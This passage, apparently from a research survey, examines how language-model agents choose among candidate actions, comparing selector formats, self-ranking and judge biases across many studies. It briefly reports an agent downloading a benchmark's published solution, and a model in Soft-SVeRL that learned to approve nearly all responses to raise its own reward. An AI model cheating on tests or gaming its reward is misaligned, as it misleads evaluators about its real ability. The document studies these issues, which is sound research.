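Compared with random picks from the same candidates, the selectors more often chose actions that edited a file, tested the latest edit or ran some other check. They less often chose actions that only read files, and they avoided malformed commands. The commands they chose were also longer on average, often because they combined several operations. Ranking by joint probability, which penalises length, would tend to favour shorter ones.

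These preferences helped the two generators in different ways. K2-Horizon's pass rate rose by 4.6 points with four candidates, while its wrong submissions fell by only 0.7 points. Most of the gain came from attempts that would otherwise have run out of context, the amount of text a model can process at once. In one task, the agent had to write a program that behaved like an existing one. Six of the eight candidates kept analysing the original, but Kimi K3 picked the one that drafted the new program, and the attempt succeeded. In four attempts without selection, the agent never produced the required file.

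A selector can make this kind of improvement without knowing exactly what each command will do, because it only has to notice that the agent has analysed enough. Qwen3.6-35B's gains seem to have required closer judgement, since they came mainly from fewer wrong submissions, which fell from 44.9% of attempts to 34.6% with eight candidates. One task limited each folder to 30 items. Kimi K3 rejected a script that would have put 31 in the main folder and chose one that kept to the limit. Three of the four attempts without selection exceeded it.

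A preference for visible progress can also make a strong selector choose a worse action. In a task that combined three data files, five candidates wrote a script with the correct labels but did not run it. Kimi K3 chose a candidate with the wrong labels because it would run its script immediately. Kimi K3 later accepted the finished work because the work passed the agent's own check, which contained the same mistake. The attempt failed, although Qwen3.6-35B had solved this task in all four attempts without selection.

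An action that makes progress can still be cheating. In one attempt, the selector repeatedly chose actions that led the agent to download the benchmark's published solution. But cheating was rare. A separate model reviewed all 2,300 successful attempts and flagged 0.7% of those with a selector and 0.9% of those without one.

Bhandari and colleagues did not have either generator choose among its own actions, and did not test a weaker selector. Their results show what a stronger model can add, but not how much of the gain the generators could have achieved themselves. Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 5.2 points on the same benchmark by ranking its own actions, which suggests that the generators could have achieved a substantial part of the gain. The comparison is only rough because that test used a different model, different agent software and pairwise judging.

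### Which format works best for agents?

Pairwise judging did best in the only one of these studies to compare all three formats. The order of the other two, listwise judging and separate scoring, is less clear. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark. The agent used GPT-4.1, now an old model, and generated four candidates at a time. Without selection, it solved 55.76% of the tasks.

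| Search method | Separate scores | Listwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N at every step | 56.36% | 58.79% |
| Beam search (continues the two best partial attempts) | 53.94% | 56.97% |
| Tree search (runs several beam searches separately) | 50.91% | 55.76% |

Listwise judging did better than separate scoring in all three comparisons, by four, five and eight tasks. With separate scores, beam search and tree search did worse than the agent working alone.

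Kang and colleagues found the opposite order with TMAX-9B. Pointwise judging beat listwise judging by 1.4 points with eight candidates and by 3.4 points with four. The gap was larger with the shorter list, so a long list can't explain why their small model did badly at listwise judging. Perhaps a model needs to be fairly capable to compare several actions in one reply. GPT-5.6 Sol handled eight at a time very well, and so did Kimi K3 when choosing for Qwen3.6-35B. But the differences between formats are small in both studies, and each study used its own prompts.

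Asking a model to choose among its candidate actions can work better than taking the action it proposes most often, though the gain may be small. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using a web-browsing agent that generated five candidates per step. On WebArena-Lite, taking the most common action gave 42.4% success, and asking a model to choose gave 42.8%. On a second benchmark, the rates were 20.2% and 27.4%.

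Lee and colleagues also took a majority vote among repeated judgements. Ten judgements per step raised success on WebArena-Lite to 44.6%, but twenty gave only 42.0%. On the second benchmark, ten gave 30.7% and twenty gave 29.3%. These declines support Tomihari and Ichikawa's warning that repeated judgements may be dependent, though some of the variation may also be due to chance.

### Frontier models as their own selectors

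There is little published evidence on how well the strongest models choose among their own next actions. The closest recent test, in *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), involves choosing skills instead. Agents that control robots built up a library of skills from earlier tasks, and before a new task, either a fixed rule or the model itself chose which skills to make available.

Three frontier models, Astra, Fable and Opus, succeeded more often on the first try when they chose their own skills. GPT-5.6 Sol's first-try success rate fell from 57.5% to 52.5%. All the published success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 tasks per model, so this drop may be only two tasks. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing on the first try from choosing its own skills, even though it was such a good selector for TMAX-9B.

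This is less contradictory than it seems, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much more knowledge than TMAX-9B and could use it at every step, but it has no such advantage when judging its own actions. If a model doesn't understand a task, it will probably misjudge its candidate actions for the same reason that it wrote bad ones. Self-ranking can still help when the errors come from random sampling, because the model may recognise a slip that it would not usually make.

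### What changing the selector can show

The proof in Bhandari and colleagues' paper explains why replacing the selector is informative. At each step, it splits the expected gain from selection into two parts:

gain = (value of the best candidate − average value) − (value of the best candidate − value of the chosen one).

The first bracket is what a perfect judge would gain over a random pick, and the second is what the actual selector loses by choosing imperfectly. Suppose the average candidate gives the agent a 40% chance of completing the task, the best gives it 60%, and the selector's pick gives it 45%. A perfect judge would gain 20 percentage points, but the selector loses 15 of them, so the net gain is 5.

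At the first step, changing the selector affects only the second bracket, since the generator and the situation are the same. After that, both brackets change because the agents have run different commands and face different situations. A better selector may lead the agent into situations where the generator also proposes better actions. The 18-point gain with GPT-5.6 Sol combines the effects of roughly 20 choices per attempt, so it doesn't measure how often TMAX-9B chose wrongly or identify which of its mistakes mattered.

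To find out whether the choice of action matters, researchers would have to return to the same situation and try every candidate. *Beyond Visual Quality* did this with simulated robots. In 42 of the situations it tested, every candidate led to the same result, so no selector could have made a difference. Terminal agents probably face many such steps too, but testing this would mean copying the environment at each one.

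A stronger selector can also use its own knowledge to guide the agent through a plan that the generator would never have followed. The 68.03% success rate therefore reflects the combined abilities of TMAX-9B as generator and GPT-5.6 Sol as selector. It was still slightly below the 71.09% that TMAX-27B achieved alone, so a much better selector did not fully make up for a smaller generator.

The results partly separate missing knowledge from poor use of existing knowledge. Switching from listwise to pairwise judging raised TMAX-9B's share of the gain from 6% to 26% without teaching it anything, so the model was probably not making full use of what it knew when judging listwise. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised the share to 40%, which may reflect new knowledge, better judging habits or both. Most of the remaining clear failures involved the effects of commands, which suggests the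 model lacked some of the knowledge it needed.

A selector can help even when it is weaker than the generator. Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, to choose among five finished attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini recovered 38% of the possible gain. But Gemini could see what each command had done, which a selector of single actions has to predict.

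For single actions, a useful test would be to have a different model of about the same ability as the generator choose among the candidates. If it did much better than self-ranking, the generator's difficulty would be partly in judging its own work. If it did no better, GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage over self-ranking would mostly come from its greater knowledge and skill.

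## Why a model misjudges its own candidates

When TMAX-9B ranked its own actions in pairs, it achieved only about a quarter of the gain that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved as selector. Several causes, alone or together, could explain such a shortfall. Some would make a selector's choices erratic without biasing them towards bad actions. Others could make the selector consistently prefer worse actions, in which case asking it again won't help.

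### Predicting what an action will do

A model can write a plausible command without working out what the command will do. When a program stops because a module is missing, the usual next step is to install the module, and training text contains that sequence many times. To judge whether installing it is the right step in a particular case, the model has to predict whether the installation will work on that system and whether it will fix the problem. This would explain why most of the clear failures that Kang and colleagues counted were caused by misjudging an action's effects.

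*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) provides a direct test in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players reveal their orders at once. In each movement phase, an agent sampled several candidate actions, a language model predicted the board after each one, and the agent chose the action with the best predicted result. This helped mainly when the model also had the other players' orders, and without them the agent gained almost nothing from the same model. An agent on a computer usually has no opponents, but its results can also depend on settings it has not read and running programs it has not detected.

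*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict how an environment would respond, and measured how many of the explicit predictions in its reasoning on terminal tasks were correct. The share rose from 69.9% before this training to 78.3% afterwards. If a selector must predict the effects of two actions to compare them, and its errors are independent, it would get both right about 49% of the time at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one.

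The trained model also did better as an agent, which the researchers attribute to its better predictions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar result for web agents, which completed more tasks when a model simulated each action first and they executed it only if the simulation succeeded.

Models also misjudge text when there are no effects to predict, so poor prediction can't be the whole explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether responses followed simple instructions, such as using no commas. The response contained everything needed to decide, but the models were right only 81% to 91% of the time.

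### The same false belief twice

Suppose a model has learned that a service reads its settings from one file, but the current version reads them from another. Most of its candidate actions will edit the wrong file. When the same model ranks the candidates, it will approve these edits and may reject the one that edits the right file. A mistyped file name is less of a problem because it conflicts with what the model has learned, so the model may detect it on a second reading.

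*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models overlook their own errors. The researchers collected 3,872 reasoning texts from six models answering questions about sound recordings. Two other models labelled every step as right or wrong, and people checked samples and settled disagreements. About 41% of the steps were wrong. Eleven models then tried to find the wrong steps.

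Four of the six models that wrote the reasoning were worse at finding errors in their own than in other models', which the researchers call self-blindness. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open models at finding errors overall. The most common error was a false claim about whether a sound was present. A model that misinterprets a recording when answering may well repeat the mistake when judging.

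Zhao and colleagues suggest that generation and judgement share the same weaknesses, but their comparison does not prove it. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on its own texts, at least four of six would do worse by chance about a third of the time. Strong models may also make subtler mistakes that any judge would find hard to spot. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to check whether other models of similar ability struggled with the same texts.

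Pombal and colleagues came closer to such a test. They asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the answers with the actual results. For each judge, they measured how often it predicted a pass for code that had failed, and divided the rate for its own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge made this error equally often for both.

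| Judge | Ratio, own code to unrelated models' code |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks because GPT-5 rarely passed failed code from unrelated models. It can't have passed more than 100% of its own failed code, so it passed at most 5% of theirs. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct.

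GPT-5's code failed only about 6% of the tests, so its remaining bugs may have been unusually hard to find. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own failed code as to pass Claude Sonnet's, and twelve times as likely as to pass Qwen's. Even on the same tests, though, some bugs may have been harder to find than others. The result could come from GPT-5 misunderstanding a task the same way when it wrote the code and when it judged it, or from a preference for its own way of writing.

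Models from different companies also share some errors. Pombal and colleagues tested five judges from different companies on cases that all the models had failed when generating, so the correct verdict was always "failed". If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, they would agree no more often than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for written instructions and 0.15 for code. Using another company's model as the selector instead of the generator would therefore remove only some of the shared errors.

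### Order, length and style

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared pairs of responses in both orders. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the order changed.

Random errors can't explain a rate this high. If a judge prefers one response and picks it with probability p each time, independently of the order, it will name different winners with probability

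2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks whichever response comes first with probability q will name different winners with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Gemma 2's verdicts changed in 78.8% of pairs, which fits the second formula if q is about 0.88. Qwen 2.5's verdicts changed in 42.1%, which could reflect random errors or a milder preference for one position. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may depend less on order.

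Whether a preference for the first position harms an agent depends on how the software orders the candidates. If it shuffles them, as Kang and colleagues did for listwise judging, the preference only adds noise. If it lists the most probable candidate first, the preference favours the most probable action. Judging each pair in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie removes the effect, but a judge like Gemma 2 would then name a clear winner in only about a fifth of pairs.

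Judges may favour long actions, whereas joint probability favours short ones. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges prefer long answers. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were more lenient towards their own code and medical advice when it was longer, perhaps because long outputs are harder to check. But preferring long actions is not always a mistake. Bhandari and colleagues' selectors also favoured longer commands, and the agents completed more tasks.

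There is less evidence on whether confident wording sways a selector. A shell command has little room for tone, and the selector in Mid-Harness did not see the generator's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation there could not influence it. However, some candidates do include claims of success, such as a message that the task is finished or a comment in a script that it fixes the bug. None of these studies tested whether such claims affect which action a selector picks.

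### Familiar text and authorship

Models also tend to favour text from their own family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, responses got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. The responses were the same for every judge, so better writing by one family can't explain the difference.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, meaning text that was easier for them to predict. Models also tended to have lower perplexity on their own outputs. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges assigned tokens a typical probability of 0.50 in responses from their own family and 0.25 in responses from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. This does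 not prove that familiarity caused the preference, because predictable text may also be better.

In self-ranking, all the candidates come from the same model, so a general preference for its own text can't change their order. A simple formula shows what can:

score = quality + bonus for own text + bonus for familiarity + random error.

A model's preference for its own candidates can change their order only if some are more familiar to it than others. Suppose one action has a quality of 7 and another has 6. If both get 1 point for being the model's own, the scores are 8 and 7, and the better action still wins. If familiarity also adds 0.5 points to the better action and 2 to the worse one, the scores become 8.5 and 9, and the worse action wins.

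The evidence suggests that familiarity affects how a model judges its own candidates, though the effect may be small. Awuni and colleagues found that a response's probability still predicted the verdict after they accounted for model family, so familiarity probably matters among texts from one family too. But Pombal and colleagues found that models rarely wrote text that had high perplexity under the same model, so one model's candidates probably differ less in familiarity than texts by different models do.

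Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open models which outputs they had written. On code, the ratio of wrongly passed failures was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for its own outputs that it did not recognise. A judge may therefore treat two of its own candidates differently if only one looks like its own work, although the recognised outputs could also have differed from the others in other ways.

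Perplexity leaves much of judges' preferences unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and judges' preferences, enough to explain roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Judges were biased towards English even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale without being told which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average ratings. But once the analysis adjusted for set quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the preference for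 their own sets was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

Judges rated sets labelled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. A selector that ranks only its own candidates would give them all this bonus, but the label could change the order if the list also included another model's actions.

These results are compatible with those on code, because a program shows the writing habits of the model that wrote it, while a list of ready-made sentences doesn't. The results suggest that models don't necessarily favour their own choices when they can't recognise them as their own.

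Researchers could test familiarity directly by giving a selector two commands that do the same thing, one worded in a common way and the other in an uncommon way. If the selector consistently scored the common wording higher, familiarity would be affecting its choice. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) correlates a text's probability with how far a model's score exceeds a human's. Researchers could adapt this measure to actions by replacing the human score with the result of running each candidate.

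### Training to answer rather than to judge

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for correct answers or completed tasks. It may never reward the model for comparing two proposals, so the model's ability to produce good actions could improve faster than its ability to rank them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own attempts when they don't have the correct answer. LongCat's developers added a training phase in which the model judged its own work.

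*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compared training models to solve mathematics problems with training them to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The researchers trained copies of three small models for 1,000 steps on one task or the other, then measured how accurately each copy judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
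|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to judge improved their judgement considerably, while training them to solve problems improved it little or not at all. The largest model's judgement improved by nearly the same amount with either kind of training. If this were also true of other large models, lack of training in judgement would be a weaker explanation for why they misjudge their candidates, but a result from one model isn't enough to establish that.

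Judging and solving are also less separate than this explanation might suggest. Models trained only to judge became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. For the 7B model, average accuracy on six problem sets was 38.4% after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve.

Training can also make a model's judgement worse. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model's training rewards depended on its own verdicts, so it could increase its reward either by writing better responses or by approving more responses. Without safeguards, the model drifted towards approving nearly everything, and its score on a test of instruction-following fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps. A model that approves every candidate can't rank them, though it doesn't favour the bad ones either.

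### How an imperfect judge limits selection

Whatever causes the errors, they limit how much a selector can gain from more candidates. Suppose 20% of a model's actions are good, and a judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 actions, it will accept 16 of the 20 good ones and 32 of the 80 bad ones. Only one accepted action in three is good:

P(good | accepted) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 1/3.

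This formula doesn't include the number of candidates. Extra candidates make the judge more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted action more likely to be good. The table is for an agent that picks at random from the accepted actions, or from all the candidates if the judge rejects every one.

| Candidates | At least one is good | Chosen action is good | Fraction recovered |
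|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 2 | 36% | 26% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 59% | 31% | 0.29 |
| 8 | 83% | 33% | 0.21 |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 33% | 0.17 |

The gap between generation and ranking grows with the number of candidates, even though the judge is equally accurate in every row. An evaluator who draws 64 candidates will therefore report a larger gap than one who draws four.

Asking the judge again helps only if its errors are random. If each verdict is independent, the share of accepted actions that are good rises from one in three after one acceptance to half after two and two-thirds after three. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* that models' ratings of the same text varied between samples, so some of their errors can average out. But if the judge accepts bad actions because of a false belief, it will accept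 them every time, and the share will stay at one in three.

A selector does worse than a random pick when it accepts a larger share of the bad actions than of the good ones. If the judge in the example accepted 90% of the bad actions, only 18% of the actions it accepted would be good, compared with 20% from a random pick. Each explanation could lead to this result under some conditions.

| Cause | Mostly noise if | Could favour worse actions if |
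|---|---|---|
| Poor prediction of effects | Errors are similar for all candidates | Bad actions have effects that are harder to predict |
| Shared false beliefs | The belief doesn't affect the choice at hand | The belief produces the bad action and approves it |
| Order | Software shuffles the candidates | Worse candidates tend to come first |
| Length and style | They are unrelated to quality | Bad actions are longer or more persuasive |
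| Familiarity | All candidates are about equally familiar | The useful action is unusual |
| Lack of training in judgement | Verdicts are merely inaccurate | Training rewarded a misleading sign of quality |

Shared false beliefs are the most likely to cause consistent harm, because the same error can make a bad action both common among the candidates and convincing to the judge. But this harm can't be dominant in the terminal tasks that Kang and colleagues studied, because pairwise self-ranking never reduced the agent's success rate in their ten tests.

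### Why the highest score is usually too high

Choosing the action with the highest score favors actions that the judge has overrated. Suppose eight actions are all worth 5 points, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the eight scores will average about 6.4. With 100 equally good actions, it will average about 7.5.

If the actions differ in true value, the highest-scoring one is usually better than average, but by less than its lead in score. When true values and random errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, about half of that lead is real and the rest is random error.

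Random errors in a judge's scores can also favour worse actions when the errors are larger for some candidates than for others, even if the scores are correct on average for every action. Suppose one action is worth 6 points and has predictable effects, so the judge always gives it a 6. Seven others are worth only 4, but their effects are hard to predict, and their scores vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 2. About 70% of the time, at least one of the seven will score above 6, and the selector will pick a worse action. With 19 such rivals, the selector picks the best action less than 4% of the time, while a random pick would find it 5% of the time.

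Two studies of simulated robots compared each candidate's score with what happened when the robot carried it out. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a world model, a program that predicts the results of actions, with a four-legged robot in a maze. At each of 300 points, they took eight plans from each of three sources, ran all 24 from exactly the same situation, and compared the predicted distance from the goal with the actual distance.

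| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | Picked the best of eight | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search for the best prediction | −0.03 | 12.0% | 17.4 |
| Recorded robot movements | 0.41 | 27.0% | 1.9 |
| Generator trained to reach goals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 1.2 |

A random pick would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. The world model did clearly better than chance on recorded movements and on plans from the trained generator, but not on plans from the long search. The overrating is an average over all eight plans, but each plan from the long search had already been selected for its good prediction. The search started from 100 random plans and adjusted them up to 90 times to improve that prediction.

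In a separate set of 720 situations, the first ten adjustments in this search reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments, the actual error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. Most of the later adjustments exploited mistakes in the world model.

An agent that chooses among eight ordinary samples puts much less pressure on its judge than this search did. The trained generator is a closer comparison, and the world model still ranked that generator's plans better than chance. When the world model chose among 100 of these plans without any adjustments, the actual error was 20.2, lower than at any measured point in the long search. The danger is greater when developers train a generator to raise its own judge's scores, as in *Soft-SVeRL*.

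Language models also overrate plans. In the Diplomacy study, agents played whole games inside a language model's simulation, and researchers then replayed their orders in the real game engine. When the simulation did not include the other players' actual orders, the plans looked more successful there than they were in the real engine.

*Beyond Visual Quality* tested a model that controls a kitchen robot and predicts the outcome of each action. The test ran 16 candidates from each of 48 situations and checked whether choosing by each of three scores would have picked successful ones. One score was the model's own estimate of success, so choosing by it was a form of self-ranking. The paper later repeated the test with longer sequences of actions and 64 new situations from all stages of the tasks.

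| How the robot's action was chosen | Success, first test | Success, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Model's own estimate | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Another model's rating of progress | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Similarity to the current image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Oracle | 79.2% | 59.4% |

In the first test, the choice of candidate mattered in only six situations, and about 18% of the candidates in those situations succeeded. Picking at random would be expected to succeed once. The candidate the model scored highest failed all six times, although a better one was available each time. This is not enough to show that the model's estimate favoured bad actions, because random picks could also fail all six times up to 31% of the time.

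In the second test, the model's own estimate recovered about 15% of the possible gain. Even this may have been luck, because candidates sometimes tied and the software then took the first. When the researchers broke ties at random, the success rate fell to 50.3%, almost the same as when picking a candidate at random.

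## Where self-ranking works: tests with checkable answers

When an agent carries out one action, researchers rarely learn what the rejected actions would have done. Mathematics problems and trivia questions have known answers, so researchers can check every candidate, including the rejected ones. These tests show more clearly when a model can rank its own work. Their results can seem contradictory, partly because researchers give similar names to different measures.

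### Four measures of the same answers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured how much better the answers a model picks by best-of-N are than its average answer. They call this improvement the generator-discriminator gap. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model endorses its own answers, which they call generator-validator consistency.

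Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models check their own answers and discarded those that did badly. They define the generation-verification gap as the gain from this filtering:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

Unlike a large generation-ranking gap, a large gap in this sense is desirable, because it means the model can distinguish many of its good answers from its bad ones.

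Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and scores each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Only answer B is correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 |
| C | No | 0.6 |
| D | No | 0.3 |

The average accuracy is 25%. If the model picks the higher-scored answer from each of the six possible pairs, it picks B, the correct answer, twice, so best-of-2 accuracy is 33%. Keeping the top half leaves A and B, for an accuracy of 50%. If a score above 0.5 counts as an endorsement, the model endorses three of its four answers. Coverage is 100%, but the top-ranked answer, A, is wrong.

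The last column of the next table shows what happens if A and B swap scores.

| Measure | Wrong answer ranked first | Right answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-2 (Saunders and colleagues) | +8 points | +25 points |
| Own answers endorsed (Li and colleagues) | 75% | 75% |
| Gain from filtering (Song and colleagues) | +25 points | +25 points |
| Generation-ranking gap | 100 points | 0 points |

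A gain from filtering doesn't show that a model can pick its best answer, because filtering helps equally if the model can only discard its worst ones.

The share of endorsed answers is an even weaker measure of ranking, since a model can reach 100% by approving everything. To prevent this, Li and colleagues sometimes asked the model for a wrong answer, which it then had to reject. In other tasks, they showed it two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and Alpaca-30B, a small open model, 59.9%. Guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4's consistency was 95.3% on trivia but 62.0% when it had to change one number in a calculation to reach a given result.

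Even this stricter measure, like the correlation in *RankAlign*, captures agreement rather than correctness. In one sample prompt, Li and colleagues ask whether 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 = 52, when the left side is 61. A model that offered this equation as a correct answer and then rejected it would count as inconsistent, even though a good selector has to reject its own wrong answers.

Agreement between a model's answer and its verdict can still carry some information about correctness. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B only on cases where the two agreed, without telling it which answers were right. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and its answers and verdicts became more accurate.

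### Mathematics, puzzles and summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained five OpenAI models to answer questions and to detect whether an answer contained flaws. The tasks included summarising one aspect of a passage, adding six-digit numbers, and finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Each model chose between two of its own answers by the probability it gave to "Yes, this has flaws".

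The models were better at judging answers than at producing them on every task, except where a model could not do the task at all. A model that never produces a correct sum has no correct answer to choose, and it probably can't check a sum either.

The models were less consistent at explaining what was wrong. Saunders and colleagues also had each model critique every answer, and rejected answers whose critiques were valid and serious. On addition and reading comprehension, this worked better than using the model's yes-or-no probability. It worked less well on summaries and logical formulas, which suggests that the models could sometimes detect a flaw they couldn't name. However, the critiques had some outside help, because people or an answer key decided which ones were valid.

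These results didn't require much of the models. Choosing between two answers takes only a slight ability to tell them apart, and people had taught the models to judge the summaries. The labellers who decided which summaries were better also missed many flaws, and they found about 50% more when they had a model's critiques to help them.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and checked each answer once. On school (GSM8K) and competition (MATH) mathematics, medium and large models always gained when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, gained nothing with nearly all methods.

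The gains from filtering were small. In one comparison where Qwen-2 models scored their own answers out of ten, filtering raised accuracy by 0.6 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.0 to 2.8 points for three larger ones. Size alone did not determine the gain, since the smallest model gained 3.4 points when it used the probability of the word "Correct" instead. The scores were also generous, with every model giving its own answers a 10 more often than any other score.

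Larger models did not gain more points, but they did gain more of what was available. Song and colleagues measure this with a relative gap, calculated for each question and then averaged:

relative gap = (accuracy of the answers kept − average accuracy) / (100% − average accuracy).

With the best checking methods, this rose steadily with training compute. Larger models had fewer wrong answers left to remove, and their mistakes were harder to spot. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gain was larger with stronger checkers and smaller with stronger generators.

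In a sudoku test by Song and colleagues, only models with about 70 billion parameters gained noticeably from filtering their own answers. Sudoku should be ideal for self-ranking, because checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. The test used 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them on average, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1%, and filtering did not help.

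Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' training text contained many worked examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku. They did not test this explanation. Still, the result shows that a task that is easy to check in principle can be hard for a particular model to check, so an evaluator can't infer from the task alone that self-ranking will work.

### A study that found almost no advantage

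Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, concluded that models are not reliably better at choosing among their answers than at writing one. They sampled several answers to each question, showed them to the same model as a numbered list, and asked it to pick the best. They then measured the accuracy of the chosen answer minus the accuracy of a random one. In the invented example above, this difference would be −25 points with the wrong answer first and +75 with the right answer first.

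The researchers tested 14 models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4-turbo, on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite false answers, and general instructions. By their count, only 2 of 56 experiments showed a statistically significant gain, though their table contains 55 results. Some models did much worse when choosing. Llama-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia, and Llama-2 70B-Chat fell from 42.5% to 36.6% on mathematics. Giving the Llama-2 chat models more examples, or examples with reasoning, did not reliably help.

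The statistical test supports the conclusion less strongly than these counts suggest. Jiang and colleagues made "choosing is no better than writing" their null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it, and treated each failure to reject it as support. But a test with too few questions can also fail to reject a false hypothesis. Both significant gains came from the trivia test, which had 17,944 questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's gain of 2.1 points on that test was significant (p = 0.01), but Llama-2 70B's gain of 2.2 points on the mathematics test, which had only 1,319 questions, was not (p = 0.12).

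The individual results are also less one-sided. Choosing raised the score in 28 of the 55 results, lowered it in 25 and left it unchanged in two. Jiang and colleagues single out four of the strongest models: Llama-3 70B, its instruction-trained version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Choosing raised these models' scores in 14 of their 15 results, by up to 2.1 percentage points on the three tests scored in percentages. That many gains would be very unlikely if choosing had no effect, but the results are not independent, and the researchers may have singled out these models because of their gains.

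A gain near zero can also mean that the model had little to choose from. GPT-4-turbo's answers to the mathematics problems were 93.6% correct on average, so for most problems every candidate was probably right. Jiang and colleagues don't report coverage, so the fraction recovered can't be calculated. When a model failed to name a valid choice, they gave it the score of its worst candidate. Such failures occurred in fewer than 5% of cases in many experiments, but even a few per cent could hide a gain of one or two points.

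They also note that a model may favour certain positions or labels in a list, and that the prompt for choosing is longer because it contains all the answers. They found similar results when they changed the order of the candidates and when they scored each one separately. The study therefore shows that older, weaker models were often poor at choosing from a list of their own answers, but it leaves open whether stronger models would benefit from doing so.

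### What newer models gain

Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, seem to be better judges. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (2025) compared how well models judged proposed plans. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters did better than ordinary models with 13 billion, but it wrote worse plans than even some smaller ordinary models. Judging was easier than generating for reasoning models. Earlier studies had often found the reverse for ordinary models.

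*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) tests self-ranking more directly. A model writes eight solutions, then compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. It compares each pair separately on five aspects, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. It sees every pair in both orders, and if its preference changes with the order, the software picks one of the two at random. The solution that wins on more aspects advances.

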